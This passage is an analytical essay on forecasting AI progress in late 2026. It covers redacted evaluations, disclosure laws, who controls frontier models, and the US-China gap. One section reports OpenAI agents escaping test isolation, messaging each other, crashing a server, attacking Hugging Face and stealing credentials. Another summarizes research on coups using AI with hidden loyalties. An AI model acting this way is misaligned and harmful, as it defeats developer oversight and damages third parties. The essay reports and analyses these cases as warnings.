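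Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Safety advocates have reason to take this argument seriously, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up would make the danger worse. Training metrics might show a competitor which methods work, and even learning that an approach succeeded could save it months of failed experiments.

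But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would be dangerous to publish. Some of what forecasters need seems much less sensitive than a training method. For instance, Anthropic could say whether its computing power for experiments had grown faster than its past trend without describing the experiments. That would help determine how much of the acceleration came from AI.

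Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, acknowledged this too on December 4 while refusing to give a British parliamentary committee the full report, and called the redactions a trade-off that the company was still assessing (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

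Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would address most of Anthropic's stated objection, because the committee could read it without publishing it. It could still leak, and the public would still have to trust the committee's reading. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

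### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

Outside evaluators of OpenAI's models used to work under tighter restrictions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

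The table compares METR's autumn work at Anthropic with two of these agreements. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
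| Length | 11 weeks | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | How well OpenAI tests for deception and similar behavior |
| Access | Internal metrics, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews | Selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests |
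| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is not allowed to include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally in the public version. Forecasters will therefore learn nothing directly from its access to those models.

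Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

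The agreements improve on the June terms, and the assessments could reveal serious safety problems. But the assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. METR's work, for example, begins with misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. None of the four agreements would give the public an independent estimate of how fast OpenAI's research is accelerating.

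### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all require developers of advanced models to disclose safety information, but their laws require much less disclosure about unreleased models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main disclosures | What officials learn about internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 1, 2026 | A public safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and confidential reports of serious incidents | Summaries of the company's own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
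| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | A public safety framework, and reports of serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Mainly what the framework and incident reports contain |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2, 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | Technical documentation, a public summary of training data, and reports of serious incidents | Notice that a model bound for the EU market has passed, or will pass, a training compute threshold |

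California's law goes furthest on internal use. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must explain publicly how they manage the risks of using their own models, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. But they write their own risk assessments and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to release them.

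The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the European market. A developer that uses a model only to speed up its own research in California may therefore have to tell European officials very little about it.

None of these laws requires a company to tell the public that it has a stronger unreleased model, how well that model scores on benchmarks, or how much it speeds up research. They also don't require companies to publish how they divide computing power between training, experiments and customers. A developer could obey all three laws and still give forecasters almost none of the information they need.

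Governments can also learn about models through voluntary testing. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. A British MP later asked about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next model. In December a minister answered that the country's AI Security Institute continued to test the most capable models before deployment, but did not confirm that Anthropic had made such a decision (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). A pause in release would not by itself stop employees from using the model.

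### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 questions about how they build, describe and distribute their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had made some questions harder and added new companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive.

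| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than the leading developers do, though IBM has fewer frontier secrets to protect. The index assesses each company's flagship model, so outsiders could learn little from even a perfect score about what employees were using privately.

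### What whistleblowers can reveal

Employees could fill some of the gaps in what outsiders know, but people who left OpenAI once risked losing their vested shares if they refused to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in 2024 after the news site Vox reported them.

California's law now protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to state or federal authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In the EU, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

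These whistleblower protections are meant for reports of danger or lawbreaking, not for informing forecasters. An engineer who thinks a new model has doubled the speed of research might have no violation to report. If the engineer did report a danger, officials could act on it without telling the public. An employee who gave a journalist figures on the speedup would have much weaker protection and might be revealing a trade secret.

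### Chinese developers

Outsiders can study many Chinese models closely because their developers publish the weights. But the weights don't show what a developer has built since, and DeepSeek and Alibaba score below average on the transparency index. METR's spring study of internal models covered four companies, all of them American.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public, so the rules do little to help outsiders learn about internal models.

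DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. That comparison doesn't measure the gap between the companies' best internal models. If DeepSeek and its American rivals each have internal models three to nine months ahead of the ones compared, DeepSeek's best internal model could be anywhere from three months ahead of its rivals' (3 + 3 − 9) to a year behind (6 + 9 − 3). These are extreme cases, but a comparison of released models can't rule them out.

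### How a hidden lead changes a forecast

Suppose the best released model can complete 40-hour tasks in December 2026, and this time horizon doubles every 131 days. A working year is 2,000 hours, or about 5.6 doublings away, so an outsider would expect a model to reach it in December 2028. If the developer has an internal model that is several months ahead, its true horizon is longer:

internal horizon = released horizon × 2^(internal lead ÷ doubling time)

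If progress is steady, the developer reaches any milestone earlier by exactly the length of its lead. If that lead is unknown but between three and nine months, a forecaster who subtracts six months from the date will be wrong by at most three months.

The error is much larger if progress inside the company has recently doubled in speed but no released model shows it yet. The right half of the table shows this case, assuming that the horizon now doubles every 65.5 days, starting from the newly released model.

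| Internal lead | Steady progress: internal horizon now | Steady progress: working-year date | Doubled speed: internal horizon now | Doubled speed: working-year date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | December 2028 | 40 hours | December 2027 |
| 3 months | 65 hours | September 2028 | 105 hours | September 2027 |
| 9 months | 170 hours | March 2028 | 730 hours | March 2027 |

The outsider's date of December 2028 is now 15 to 21 months too late. The lead still accounts for three to nine of those months, and the unseen acceleration adds another 12. With a nine-month lead, the internal model's horizon would already be 18 times as long as the released model's.

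Outsiders could also mistake a change in release policy for a change in the speed of research, because a change in the release gap can distort the measured rate of progress. If the gap grows from three months to nine over a year, the public sees only six months of progress in that year, and a true doubling time of 131 days looks like 262 days. If the gap shrinks from nine months to three over a year, the public sees 18 months of progress in 12 months, and the doubling time looks like 87 days.

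According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, a fairly small correction. Outsiders have no comparable public estimate for OpenAI or Google DeepMind and can't assume the correction would be as small there.

Some forecasts don't need this adjustment. The LEAP panel's AGI milestone requires a system to be for sale, so an internal model doesn't count. But a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist for months before anyone outside the company knew, so even if a forecast of its arrival in 2027 is right, the public might not find out until 2028.

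## Who controls an advanced AI system

Several people and organizations may have the power to use, change or shut down an advanced AI system at the same time. An outsider who learned that a company had built a Superhuman AI Researcher would still not know who held those powers. A chief executive may decide what a model works on, while an engineer can copy its weights, a cloud supplier owns its computers and a government can restrict its sale. The securities filings of 2026 contain much more about shareholders' votes than about the other kinds of control.

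### Six layers of control

| Layer | Usual holder | Public evidence | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and sometimes a partner with a license | License announcements | Who can copy the files |
| Computers | Cloud companies, chip owners and the developer | Supply contracts in securities filings | Prices, conditions and who uses which machines |
| Training and instructions | Executives and engineers | Published rules for the model's behavior | Who can change an internal model, and who must approve |
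| Votes and board seats | Founders, a trust or a foundation | Charters and prospectuses | Side agreements and how directors reach decisions |
| State power | Governments and courts | Laws, orders and public agreements | Classified orders and informal requests |
| The model's own behavior | Nobody with certainty | Safety tests and incident reports | Failures that nobody has noticed or disclosed |

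A person can hold one layer of control over an AI system without holding the others. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa during unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the standing instructions it gives the model. Whoever made the change needed access to those instructions, but not shares or a board seat. A forecast that a particular company will "control" the first Superhuman AI Researcher therefore needs to specify which kind of control.

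### Anthropic's founders and trust

Seven co-founders and a trust share control of Anthropic through five classes of stock, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed the statement on October 26, ahead of its planned stock market listing.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
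| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven co-founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Since 847 million shares are about 5% of the company, the seven together own roughly 10% of it. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but neither doing so nor issuing more stock would reduce their 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic warns that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Dina (2026)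 reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, an eighth co-founder, has no part in the Class F share.

If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders effectively decide. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so new shareholders would need longer to take over the board.

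The trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that trustees elect their own successors. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so their power comes mainly from choosing directors. The founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

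The trust can lose its majority on the board when one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, it had the right to choose four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. The other directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have cast the deciding vote. The trust could have fixed this by appointing a fourth director, but until it did, it had less power than a reader of the charter would expect.

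### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Before the October filing, outsiders could not read the trust agreement or the shareholder agreements. Anthropic attached the trust agreement and the founders' agreement to the filing, along with supply contracts and two documents that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts.

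Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, but Anthropic withheld the targets. It also withheld chip prices and the amounts of computing capacity that unlock Amazon's money. US securities rules let a company omit terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning important to investors. A term could be unimportant to investors but still matter a great deal for control of advanced AI.

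Anthropic's suppliers have more influence than their lack of votes suggests. A supplier that delivered chips six months late could change Anthropic's research plans more than a shareholder with 5% of the votes. Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion by early November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash for chip rent. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it.

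The charter's one rule directly about the weights, as loops reports it, requires Anthropic to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. This presumably gives the directors a chance to stop the transfer. The ownership documents don't identify which employees can copy the weights, start a large training run or give instructions to the strongest internal model.

### OpenAI's foundation

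OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the corporation's directors through special voting rights, which don't depend on the size of its stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26% of the company at the time of the reorganization, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

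The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to OpenAI's reorganization. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware wording quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

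Critics doubted that the Foundation would use these powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in a 2026 trial, when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the reorganization, reported this testimony and called it encouraging, but complained that nobody had disclosed when or why the committee acted.

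The group's strongest criticism is that the directors were mostly supervising themselves. In September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano has since joined the committee and will only observe the company's board, without a vote, which makes him a second exception. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that it had any staff.

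OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board also had legal authority that it could not enforce. It fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board could not run the company without its staff, and Altman was back within five days.

OpenAI has published less about its ownership than Anthropic has. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June. OpenAI has not published the contract language that defines "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which decisions the committee can block. It also has not confirmed that the committee's rights would survive a stock market listing. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032 under a 2025 agreement, so OpenAI's board is not the only authority over them.

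### Google and SpaceX

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, own most of the Class B shares and have just over half of all the votes, so they can choose the whole board without anyone else's support.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years trying and failing to negotiate a legal structure that would limit Google's control. Alphabet's filings show who elects its directors, but they cover a large advertising and cloud business and contain little about who may use or change an unreleased Gemini model.

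SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and, according to regulatory filings from before the merger, held about 79% of its votes but only about 42% of its shares. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. No body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation can overrule Musk. Legal control of xAI is therefore easier to identify than control of Anthropic, but fewer people could stop a bad decision.

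### What the US government can ask for

A government can limit what a company's owners do with a model through export licenses, court orders and its own purchases. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether OpenAI's safety committee reviewed it.

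On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The companies will choose their auditors before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The accord may still give officials regular contact with the labs, which could matter more than its formal terms.

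Informal influence is much harder to see. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, 2026) adds that the agency wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

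On December 5 the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, so readers can't tell whether the companies refused the request, accepted part of it or were still negotiating.

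The agency may have had good reason to make the request privately, since publicity could have alerted attackers. But the public learned about it only because somebody spoke to a reporter. Outsiders can't estimate how many similar requests have stayed secret, so the absence of a public order is weak evidence that officials are leaving a lab alone.

### State direction in China

Chinese officials have broader formal powers over companies. A 2017 law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and developers must register public chatbots and keep their output within political limits. The state sometimes takes a small stake in a company that comes with unusual influence. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

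Press reports give a few examples of Chinese officials intervening in AI development. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek had to return to Nvidia's chips for training because of technical problems. The following month the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

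In these cases, officials influenced which hardware companies use, but this isn't evidence that officials chose experiments or held the weights of unreleased models. China had not visibly merged its AI companies into one national effort by August 2026, but its government would not need to merge them if it quietly received copies of every leading model.

### Whose model is running on the chips?

Many developers rent computers, which can hide who is using them. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 Nvidia chips and rents them to a firm in Singapore, which rents them on to a Chinese developer. The developer's engineers log in over an encrypted connection, and the chips never enter China. The Malaysian company appears in customs records and the Singapore firm appears in the data center's billing records, but the Chinese developer appears in neither.

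A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this kind of arrangement. It requires a license for advanced AI chips meant for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). Earlier controls focused on where the chips went, which did little to stop customers from using them over the internet.

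The new rule gives data center operators a reason to find out who their final customers are, but enforcement will depend on what those customers tell them. A developer could spread its work across several firms with no visible connection, so that none seemed to use much computing power. Operators could look for signs of a large training run in electricity use and network traffic. Inspecting the work itself would expose customers' secrets and drive many customers away.

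The rule could still have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

Renting also divides control over a running model. The tenant can change the model's goal, which the data center's owner can't easily do, but the owner can switch the machines off even if the tenant objects.

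### When somebody copies the weights

A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about four and a half hours. A thief could copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so the theft might go unnoticed.

If someone stole a copy of the model, the developer would keep legal control of that copy but lose actual control. It would still own the trade secrets and could sue the thief if it could identify them. But even a unanimous vote by its directors to forbid some use of the model would not affect the stolen copy. The thief could also retrain the copy to remove its safety limits, and the developer could not fix a dangerous flaw it later discovered in the copy.

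Someone who steals an AI model still needs computers to run it, and with a tenth as many chips as the developer could run only about a tenth as many copies at the same speed. An ordinary stolen model also becomes outdated as its developer releases better ones. A stolen Superhuman AI Researcher would be more valuable because it could help the thief build its successors. A forecaster who thinks such a system is close should therefore give more weight to theft when predicting who will control later systems.

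Companies may not disclose a theft of model weights even if they detect it, because an announcement could embarrass them or help other attackers. So outsiders who see no evidence of a theft can't safely conclude that the developer has the only copy.

### When the model acts on its own

A company can keep its weights, computers and voting rights and still lose control of what its models do. In 2026, OpenAI's models found ways to communicate and reach the internet from test environments that should have isolated them. Not For Private Gain draws on OpenAI's disclosures to describe what followed:

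- By May, staff had noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand its significance.
- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.
- About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.
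- OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

OpenAI's legal owners stayed the same throughout. The company's systems for monitoring the models' reasoning did not run on these tests, and the public doesn't know whether the Foundation's safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings. A committee with the power to stop a model can't do so in time if nobody recognizes that something is wrong.

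AI agents also make theft harder to prevent, because one with administrator access might be able to copy valuable files without a human spy. The incident shows that a company's models can do things that none of its owners or directors wanted, even when the chart of those people is accurate. OpenAI's agents did not need a plan for world domination to cause serious damage, and their behavior is not evidence that they had one.

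### Could a small group take control in secret?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the danger of an AI that obeys too few people. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, even an established democracy. It names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters.

*AI-enabled coups* begins by explaining why coups are difficult today. According to its summary, even a dictator relies on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or warn others. If AI could do their work, a plot would need far fewer willing people.

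A plot is much easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 2% chance of exposing it each month. With 50 people, the chance that it stays secret for six months is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. With five people, it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its report, identifies three ways advanced AI could create the danger of a coup. An institution's leaders might make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into a model that other people then use and trust. Or a few people might keep AI's most powerful abilities for themselves. A hidden loyalty is especially hard for outsiders to detect because it requires influence over training, which shareholder registers don't record.

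For such a group to succeed, several things would have to be true:

- The AI outperforms top human experts at work that matters for seizing power, such as strategy and cyber operations.
- It reliably does what the group wants.
- Nobody who might resist has AI of similar ability.
- Anyone with the authority to stop the group finds out too late.

OpenAI's July incident is a reason to doubt the second condition, because a developer that can't keep its agents inside a test environment might also fail to make them loyal to a secret group. But a plot could succeed without perfect obedience, and a failed attempt could still do great harm.

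The third condition, exclusive access, looks unlikely while several companies have similar models. But during an intelligence explosion, a two-month lead could contain a lot of progress. If research ran at 20 times its normal speed, two months would produce as much progress as more than three years at the old rate. Whether a small lead could become exclusive access therefore depends partly on how fast AI will improve itself, which is disputed.

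Critics can also object that taking over a country requires more than intelligence. People still operate most weapons, police stations and power plants, and many of them would resist an obviously illegal order. I think this makes a coup by a small team within a company unlikely in the next year or two. The objection is weaker for a head of state, who already has legal authority over armed people and could use AI to replace those who refused.

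The usual safeguards are to test models for hidden loyalties, record who changes them, and prevent any individual from using the strongest systems unsupervised. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* raised, without endorsing it, the "cynical" possibility that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise the labs, or race even harder against China, concentrating power further. Another commenter replied that any one person's chance of winning such a struggle is tiny, which gives most people a reason to support shared control. That reason would be weakest for someone who already ran the leading AI project and expected to win.

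## Predicting which company or country will lead

To predict who will build transformative AI first, forecasters compare developers' model scores, computing power, money and talent, and sometimes look at betting odds. In late 2026 most of this evidence favors American companies, but forecasters can infer little from it about which of those companies has the best unreleased model.

### Measures of who is ahead

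On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI now also calculates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

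The ranking of models on the index changes too often to predict much about who will lead in 2030. Astra and Opus 5.5 shared first place on October 23 and lost it within 17 days. The index is also limited to models that Epoch can test.

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The computing power that chipmakers add worldwide doubles every nine months. If both countries' totals grow at that rate, China will reach the United States' current level in about 26 months (9 × log₂(72 ÷ 10)).

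Chinese models are much less than 26 months behind American ones, so a country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to capability. Several rival companies split the American total and use many of their chips to serve customers. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad.

Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. If the highest estimate is right, China has almost 50% more computing power than the median implies.

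Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which developed the two highest-scoring models, rent most of their chips, so a ranking by ownership would miss them.

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap in private investment is even larger, with $285.9 billion invested in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026), which summarized Stanford University's AI Index. The investment figures exclude government money and what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own profits. Revenue understates how widely Chinese models are used, because anyone can run the ones with published weights without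 paying the developer.

The same index found that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States had fallen sharply. This could weaken American companies over a decade, but it doesn't help much in predicting who will lead in 2027, because most of the people who will build next year's models already work at the labs.

Prediction markets let people bet on which company will have the top model at the end of a month. They often settle the bets using Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The odds respond quickly to news, but they only forecast a public ranking a few weeks ahead.

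State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese developer will overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. That would be weaker evidence of a Chinese lead than it sounds, because the American model it overtakes may no longer be its developer's flagship. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking while costing 40% less, but Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June.

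### How far behind is China?

The table compares estimates from Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project, CAISI (the US government's AI testing center), Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

| Source | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Society, 2026 | Best models | 2 to 3 months, down from 12 to 14 |
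| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | ECI | About 4 months in one version, 7 in another |
| Epoch AI | ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Possible effect of new restrictions | Up to 9 months |

The two versions of the AI Futures Project's August update give different estimates of how far China lags in AI. The version on the group's website gives about seven months. The version on a discussion forum gives four months but adds that the true gap is arguably larger. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so a four-month gap would mean that China had an equally capable model by August, which the group thought was false.

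The lower figure may describe the gap between open-weight and closed models rather than the gap between Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company can keep its strongest model closed, and an American company can publish one. The open-weight gap also varies by skill. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

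Some analysts give the gap between the US and China as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. Converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. A 6% gap might take a year to close on a test that the best models have nearly mastered, but a few weeks on a new one.

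scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model, and it will be longer if chip controls slow Chinese developers down.

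Sentinel, a group of forecasters who monitor global risks, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. The group calls that score "Fable-level", after the model that Anthropic released in June 2026. It therefore saw about a one-in-four chance that China would take more than nine months to catch up with that model.

Seven months is a reasonable central estimate of how far released Chinese models lag behind American ones. It matches Epoch's average and is close to CAISI's figure, but CAISI tested only one Chinese developer's model, and Kimi K3 came out three months later.

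### The gap between unreleased models

In a race to automate research, the gap between the best American and Chinese internal models matters most. It is wider than the gap between released models if American companies' internal models are further ahead of their released ones than Chinese companies' are. For example, if the released models are seven months apart, and internal models are six months ahead of released ones in the US and two months ahead in China, the internal gap is 11 months.

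The gap between released models could also stay the same while the gap between internal models grows. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese developer can distill an American model only if it can send that model questions, so it usually has to wait for the model's release. If American companies kept their best models private for longer, Chinese developers could stay seven months behind the released models while falling further behind the private ones.

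### What chip controls could do to release dates

Moonshot reportedly expects to release major models half as often if the new US rule cuts off its rented Nvidia chips. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Moving to the slower schedule would therefore increase the developer's average public gap by three months, say from seven to ten, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. The models would probably also be weaker because the developer would have less computing power.

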